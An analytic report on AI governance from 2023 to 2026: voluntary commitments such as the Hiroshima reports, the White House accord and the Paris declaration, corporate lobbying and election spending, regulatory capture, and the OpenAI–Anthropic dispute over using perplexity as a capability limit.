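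Many organisations have pledged to report but not yet done so. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version and named more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete it (OECD (2026)). Six months later, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the OECD's site. Mistral and Amazon were among those without one, though Amazon had reported in 2025. These companies may still report, because the OECD had set no final deadline, only a 1 September cutoff for inclusion in its next review.

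The first reports hardly support the OECD's (2026) statement that participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices". Bogen and colleagues found that the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen of the 24 organisations in their study described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of someone else's system. If one company describes its general policy on testing and another lists the tests it ran on its newest model, a reader cannot tell which company tests more.

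The second version deals with part of this problem by giving AI developers and users different questions. But *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, points out that the new version still has no questions about which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses each risk. A company could therefore complete the report without naming any risk from its own products.

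According to its disclaimer, the OECD also publishes the answers without reviewing or verifying them, and taking part does not certify compliance with the code. In earlier interviews by researchers at the University of Tokyo, participants objected to a proposal to score the reports. Their objection is understandable because the questions leave so much room for interpretation, but without common questions or scores, a customer has little reason to choose one company over another because of its report. The reports are more useful to other companies, as a source of ideas, and to the organisations that found gaps in their own procedures while writing them.

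### The Paris declaration

Governments and companies tried again on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI in Paris. In the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might include testing protocols and risk assessments.

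Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to have mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. A developer that has never allowed an outside evaluation could argue that none was appropriate, or that allowing one would depart from its existing practices.

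Another passage commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Its effect depends on the country, so two signatories may have quite different duties. In the EU, the AI Office can identify the relevant rules. Neither Britain nor the American federal government has such a standard for frontier models.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considered the declaration too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. In that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to set their own thresholds. It offers more on evaluation. If the signatories produce a common format for test results, it would directly address the problem in the Hiroshima reports, but they set no date for doing so.

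### Who signed what

The first signatories were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society organisations also signed, and the declaration stayed open to others. By the next day, the Dutch government's list also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but, without explanation, no longer included the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

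Six companies had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. Only Anthropic and OpenAI were on both original lists, and the later Dutch list added no company that would increase the overlap. Fourteen companies had signed at least one of the two documents, so the share that had signed both was

2 ÷ 14 ≈ 14%.

The table compares ten large developers, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments.

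| Company | Hiroshima report | White House accord | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 2025 and 2026 | Yes | No |
| Meta | None | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | None | Yes | No |
| xAI | None | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | 2025 and 2026 | No | Yes |
| Cohere | 2026 | No | Yes |
| Mistral | None, but pledged | No | Yes |
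| Amazon | 2025 | No | No |

In 2024 these companies had all signed the same text. By the end of 2026 they were divided between two newer ones, except for Amazon, which had signed neither. The commitments in the two texts also differ. Google has promised the White House that it will hire an external auditor, and Microsoft has joined the Paris promise on shutdown mechanisms, but neither has made the other's promise. Either company may do both in practice, but an outsider trying to hold them to their promises would have to use a different document for each.

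Voluntary instruments can therefore fragment governance when different companies join different ones, even if every text is sensible. The accord took shape at a lunch in Washington among American companies, while Paris attracted several European and Canadian ones. Neither includes Chinese developers. They could not easily take part in the Hiroshima reports either, because China meets none of the eligibility conditions. Bogen and colleagues explain that organisations had to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or a related partnership, or that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation.

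The governments that sign also change from one declaration to the next. At the earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, China, South Korea and the EU were among 60 signatories of a statement on AI, but the United States and Britain did not sign, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a British spokesperson who thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. Britain joined the November 2026 declaration, which covers both subjects much more fully. China and the United States did not join, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

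### Why the rules differ

Security concerns explain some of the largest differences between countries. China's registration system grew out of its control of online information, and its officials would probably have required something similar even if no company had made a safety pledge. Rivalry between the United States and China also makes it harder for either to sign a text that involves sharing information about dangerous incidents. Britain also has security reasons to avoid a dispute with American developers, since it relies on their models to find flaws in government computer systems.

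Industrial policy pulls governments towards lighter rules. Japan's act mainly promotes AI, and South Korea's also provides for supporting the industry. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a major package to help domestic AI firms grow, less than a fortnight after Narayan had warned developers not to release systems they cannot control. But nearly every government wants an AI industry, so this motive alone cannot explain why South Korea wrote enforceable duties and Japan didn't. Legal tradition explains that difference better. A Japanese ministry can often get a company to act by asking, which makes penalties seem less necessary.

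Other developments have made the rules more alike. South Korea chose the same computing threshold as California and New York. The safety frameworks that companies began publishing in 2023 gave legislators on several continents a common starting point. Public testing institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere have cooperated since 2024 through an international network, and the Paris declaration gives that network a role in making results more comparable. This convergence is mostly about methods, since countries can agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone build a weapon and still disagree about who may order its developer to stop.

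The choice of voluntary rules explains rather little of the difference between national laws, because each country's approach is older than the main pledges. South Korean legislators had been introducing AI bills since 2020, Japan had relied on guidelines for years, and the British government had already decided against a new AI law for the time being in a March 2023 paper. Japan and South Korea both took part in the summits and supported the Hiroshima process, yet only South Korea passed a law with penalties for developers. The comparison is imperfect, because several large Japanese companies have filed Hiroshima reports and no large South Korean company has.

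Britain since 2024 is the most likely exception. Ministers promised a law and then kept postponing it while their institute tested models by agreement with developers. Those agreements probably made the delay easier to defend, and a law that angered developers could put the institute's access at risk. But ministers cite access to foreign models and the need for international agreement as their reasons, and have not claimed that companies' promises are good enough.

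Voluntary rules apply only to those who agree to them. Meta refused to sign the European code but remained subject to the AI Act. It also stayed out of the Paris declaration, so it took on none of the declaration's duties, and the signatories had no way to make it join. A binding treaty would not necessarily solve this, since governments can also decline to sign one. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding on countries that ratify it, but Csernatoni notes that it has no robust mechanism for compliance reporting or enforcement.

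## 2023 to 2026: how large technology firms shaped the rules

Companies decide which voluntary commitments to sign, and the largest often help write them. They also influence binding rules in at least five ways. They draft texts, steer what officials discuss, control information officials need, spend money on lobbying and elections, and can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a smaller rival.

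### Influence, agreement and capture

A rule that suits a company doesn't prove that the company influenced it, because officials may have wanted the same rule anyway. To tell whether the company influenced the rule, a researcher needs to know what officials planned before the company approached them, what it asked for, and how the text then changed. The researcher also has to rule out other causes, such as new evidence or an identical request from the company's critics.

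California's SB 1047 meets most of this test. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to limit penalties against developers whose models had not yet harmed anyone. Legislators made both changes in August, and Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

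Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. The veto is harder to attribute to the companies, because several academics and members of Congress also opposed the bill, and Newsom could have reached his objection without any company's help.

Whether influence counts as regulatory capture depends on the definition. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, Anthropic captured SB 1047, even if its changes improved the bill. Under the narrower definition, capture occurs only if the public ends up worse off, which is much harder to establish.

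### Who drafted the accord

The 2026 White House accord is the clearest case of a company drafting rules for itself. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* that the idea came out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping in the week before the signing. According to the same report, Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests.

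This account relies on several anonymous sources. Semafor cited three, and Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

An earlier phone call makes the accord look more like an attempt to forestall regulation. That summer the White House was considering a national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that Zuckerberg objected to the plan when Trump phoned him in the week of 17 August. He argued that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to scrap the plan. About six weeks later, he drafted the accord, which created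 no regulator.

The timing suggests that the pledge led Trump to drop the plan, but doesn't prove it. He disliked new restrictions on AI and might have dropped the plan anyway. According to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, industry would have run either regulator that officials were considering, so the accord did not displace an independent government agency. Still, FINRA can fine and expel its members, and nobody can do either under the accord.

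### Company access to the European code

The European Commission used a more formal process for its code of practice. Independent experts chaired the drafting groups and published three drafts for comment before the final text. But model developers also had dedicated workshops with the chairs. The Commission's reason was that these companies would have to follow the code.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, objected in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that this gave developers a structural advantage. Most civil society groups had to rely on large online meetings and written comments. A charity that comments in writing may never learn of a drafter's doubts, which a developer in a small workshop can answer on the spot.

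At least one important change between drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI favored developers. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess. The third, in March 2025, listed it only as a risk to consider. The chairs may have had a legal reason for the change, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can also discriminate.

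Other provisions went against the companies. The final code kept the requirement for outside evaluators, and Meta refused to sign. Groups representing authors, musicians and publishers complained that the copyright rules were too weak, while xAI called them an overreach. Developers clearly had better access than others, but measuring what they gained from it would require comparing all their requests, including those that failed, with all the changes.

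### Voluntary rules as a counter-offer

Companies and their allies have sometimes openly proposed voluntary rules as an alternative to law. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for developers of general-purpose models, at first without sanctions. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied against strict duties. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the compromise of December 2023 included them but let developers use codes to comply.

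OpenAI made a comparable offer in the United States in March 2025. In its submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it proposed that developers get relief from state AI laws in return for voluntarily cooperating with the federal government on national security. This proposal is better evidence of intent to forestall regulation than anything in the 2023 White House commitments, which the companies presented as a stopgap until there were laws.

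Neither offer succeeded, since Europe passed binding duties and Congress has not preempted state laws. The two cases show that companies see voluntary rules as something to bargain with and that legislators can turn the bargain down.

### The dispute over perplexity

Companies can also influence a debate before anyone drafts a rule, by choosing how to measure the problem. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on the capability of AI models, using a score called perplexity as a shared measure. C-Level Folha's *Cientista da OpenAI propõe limitar uso de IA no setor* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea. Eight days later, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place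 before each increase.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. If the logarithm is a natural one, then

perplexity = e^loss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives two of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. The corresponding perplexities are

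e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 and e^0.76 ≈ 2.1.

A seemingly small improvement in prediction thus separates an early chatbot from a model that does original mathematics. One reason to take loss seriously as a measure is that it falls fairly smoothly as models improve, while scores on many other tests jump or reach their maximum.

OpenAI had tracked its score privately since at least 2019 before it published the data with a policy proposal based on them. Publication helped outsiders, but they still cannot recompute the score because OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code. Anthropic similarly controlled information by redacting most of the evidence about its research that METR found most informative.

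Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's losses but objecting that the companies' scales are not comparable because each company uses different code. In an invented example, two equally capable models might score 0.72 and 0.80 because the first company's code is more repetitive and therefore easier to predict. A limit of 0.76 would stop the first company and let the second continue.

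Kaplan's other objection was that the score misses what happens after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss near 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Most of the difference came from later training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. A company that reached a limit on loss could keep improving its models this way, which Kaplan warned in the post "may be a more dangerous path".

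The example is a good argument against a limit on perplexity alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's full proposal, which C-Level Folha reports was for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Outsiders also cannot recompute Anthropic's own index, just as they cannot recompute OpenAI's loss.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. A limit on pretraining would do the most harm to whichever developer is furthest ahead in it, but outsiders can't tell which one that is while the companies' scales differ. Kaplan was lead author on a 2020 paper that made loss a standard way to predict progress, which gives him unusual authority on the subject, but he also works for OpenAI's main rival.

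The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name neither an outside verifier nor a government overseer, while Kaplan's post raises the idea of evaluators working inside the companies. The proposals could still lead to strict limits. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its top models in September at "a real competitive cost". But two companies have set the terms of a debate on how powerful AI may become, using data that only they hold.

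### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted the most direct study of these routes, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They asked 17 policy experts which outcomes would count as regulatory capture in American AI policy and how companies try to achieve them. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The table lists the methods they mentioned most often.

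| Method | Interviews, out of 17 | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering attention towards some issues and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct persuasion |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, for example through funding |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials and the public learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Gaining deference because officials admire the companies |
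| Media capture | 7 | Influencing how journalists cover AI |

This list omits compliance costs, although people often cite them when they accuse large firms of wanting regulation. It also omits election spending, but the study was published almost a year before the first large AI political fund was launched.

These numbers count how many experts mentioned a method, not how often it works. Experts may also notice a company's influence more readily when the company wins. With only 17 experts, all discussing the United States, a difference of 10 to 9 means nothing, though the gap between 15 and 7 is probably real. The study is a good guide to what researchers should look for, but much weaker evidence that capture has occurred.

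Written comments to regulators provide a more direct test, because a researcher can compare each request with the final rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) applies this approach to AI by studying how commenters use them to introduce evidence to regulators. In an older study, the political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They concluded that agencies tended to change rules in the direction that businesses wanted but not in the direction that other commenters wanted. The method would miss most of the cases described here, though, because nobody files public comments on accords that executives agree to informally.

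### Federal lobbying

Lobbying is better documented because American law requires quarterly reports. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

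The newer companies account for much of the growth in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft around $5 million, about as much as in previous years.

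Technology is a modest part of American lobbying as a whole. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* counts $20 million for leading technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations in the first three months of 2026. At that rate they would spend $80 million in a year. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* puts all federal lobbying in 2025 at $5.33 billion, so their share would be about

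80 ÷ 5,330 ≈ 1.5%.

The spending totals don't show what the money achieved or which policies it supported. POGO notes that companies' positions vary, and Anthropic has lobbied for some AI rules, although a campaigner told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Spending is also a poor measure of access. The August telephone call between Trump and Zuckerberg cost almost nothing, but it may have mattered more than a year of meetings between lobbyists and congressional staff.

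### The 2026 elections

AI interests also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Two rival networks led the spending on congressional races. In California's legislative races, Meta and Google were the main funders of California Leads. Meta also funded committees for state races elsewhere, including in Texas and Illinois.

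| | Leading the Future | Public First | California Leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Meta and Google |
| What it sought | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards | Moderate Democrats instead of more left-leaning ones |
| Examples of spending | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; about $10 million in the general election | About $15 million for Bores | $17 million |
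| Results | Bores lost, but so did its largest bet in a competitive general election race | Bores lost | Almost all tech-backed candidates won |

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on the condition that the money not go towards elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. The condition probably matters less than it appears to, because a donation that pays for the network's other work frees more of its other money for campaigns.

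The largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network didn't obviously gain a more sympathetic member of Congress. Its spending may still have discouraged other legislators from introducing AI bills, for fear of facing a well-funded opponent, but election results would not show that effect. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores thought the spending had raised the profile of the issue.

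After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that contested general election races had received only 5% of their direct spending. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, which suggests that the swing to the Democrats mattered more than views on AI regulation.

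Some accounts exaggerate the AI industry's defeat by grouping it with the cryptocurrency industry's. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million to crypto. Win rates can also overstate success. The main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, or 56%.

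Technology companies did much better in California. In one Assembly primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million to promote Mark Pulido, a city councillor, and attack Ada Briceño, a labour leader whose own polling had put her well ahead of him. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Pulido advanced to the November election and won the seat. He is one of at least nine business-backed Democrats who will join the legislature, according to Wolffe (2026) in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*.

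KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* notes that most of these wins came in safe Democratic districts. The companies wanted to influence which Democrats won rather than help a party, and in a safe district the choice between two Democrats decides who takes the seat. Johnson and Kimelman's *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) reports that technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups in the state's legislative races. The companies wanted to resist a growing volume of state rules, and their success depends on how the new members vote.

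Money and access also have less influence when the public is hostile. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and on election day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Within three days of the vote, the White House called off a technology panel that included Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*).

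### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Large firms may gain from a rule they did nothing to bring about. The best measurements of this come from research on privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how more than 27,000 websites used outside technology suppliers before and after May 2018, when the EU began to enforce its privacy law, the GDPR. One week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%.

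Most of the overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. The study therefore supports the claim that demanding rules can favour large firms, at least for a while. It does not support the claim that fragmented rules do, because the change followed a single law that applied across the EU.

In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Licensing could have kept out new competitors, and critics suspected that this was OpenAI's aim. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that the largest have preferred to exploit existing rules. OpenAI's retreat from licensing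 fits this view.

The American frontier AI laws give incumbents little protection from newcomers, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the heaviest duties. Incumbents are more likely to benefit from laws on ordinary uses of AI, such as Colorado's, which has no exemption for small employers.

### Which fragmentation large firms oppose

Regulatory fragmentation can help large firms. They can pay lawyers in every jurisdiction and, unlike most charities, can send lobbyists to fifty state legislatures. They can also choose which agreements to accept. Google signed the White House accord, Microsoft signed the Paris declaration, and xAI accepted one chapter of the European code. When one state passes a mild law, companies can ask the next state to match it for consistency, an argument that made it easier for New York to weaken its original bill.

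Yet some of the industry's richest people have spent heavily to end the patchwork of state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs that set out to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promote them. The donors would have little reason to do this if fragmentation mainly benefited their companies.

Paperwork alone is unlikely to explain their spending. Suppose that each state's AI law cost a large developer $1 million a year. This figure is invented and probably high for most states. Laws in all fifty would then cost

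50 × $1 million = $50 million a year,

which is half of the roughly $100 million with which Leading the Future started, and only a small fraction of what a leading developer earns. The donors are probably more worried about what a state might one day require, such as a limit on what they may release.

The backers also differ. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm invests in many startups, which find it harder than large companies do to follow different state laws. The firm may therefore want uniform rules for reasons that do not apply to Meta or Google.

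Companies' positions on a moratorium on state laws that imposes no federal duties help show whether they want uniform rules or light ones. A company that wanted only uniformity would accept a strict national law as readily as no law at all. Leading the Future asks for both a single rulebook and light regulation, so it opposes the strictness of state laws as well as their variety. Amodei criticised the ten-year moratorium in June 2025 as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. OpenAI first offered to cooperate voluntarily in exchange for relief from state laws, but later supported California's auditing laws and mandatory national requirements.

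Companies fight hardest against fragmentation that could impose new duties on them without their consent, and they tolerate other kinds much more easily. They rarely campaign against gaps, such as the lack of any frontier law in most states. Differences between sectors' rules also draw less opposition from model developers, because hospitals, banks and employers bear most of those duties. Companies themselves create differences between voluntary commitments when they sign one text and not another.

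### Disagreement, defeat and expertise

There is plenty of evidence that large firms do not simply get the rules they want. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. California passed SB 53, with Anthropic's support, the year after SB 1047 was vetoed. The European Parliament rejected self-regulation for general-purpose models.

Companies also disagree with each other. Anthropic supported the amended SB 1047 while OpenAI opposed it, their executives financed opposite sides of the same primary, and their scientists dispute how to measure progress. These disputes help officials, who can compare one company's claims with another's, but they offer no protection where the companies share an interest. For example, every frontier law so far lets each developer choose its own thresholds for danger. An investigator looking for regulatory capture should start there,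 because no leading developer has an obvious reason to point out the problem.

Officials also need companies' expertise, and a regulator who refused to talk to developers would write worse rules. But *Law Proofing the Future* observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those who know more, and that the dominant companies who supply the answers have their own interests. Officials therefore need to be able to check what they hear. Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model itself when a developer gives it access, while a state legislator with two assistants usually has to choose which account to believe.

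The perplexity dispute shows how officials could reduce this dependence. A public testing institute could collect unpublished code, keep it secret from every developer, and test each company's models on it. The scores would then be comparable, and the government would no longer have to rely for them on the companies it might want to restrain.
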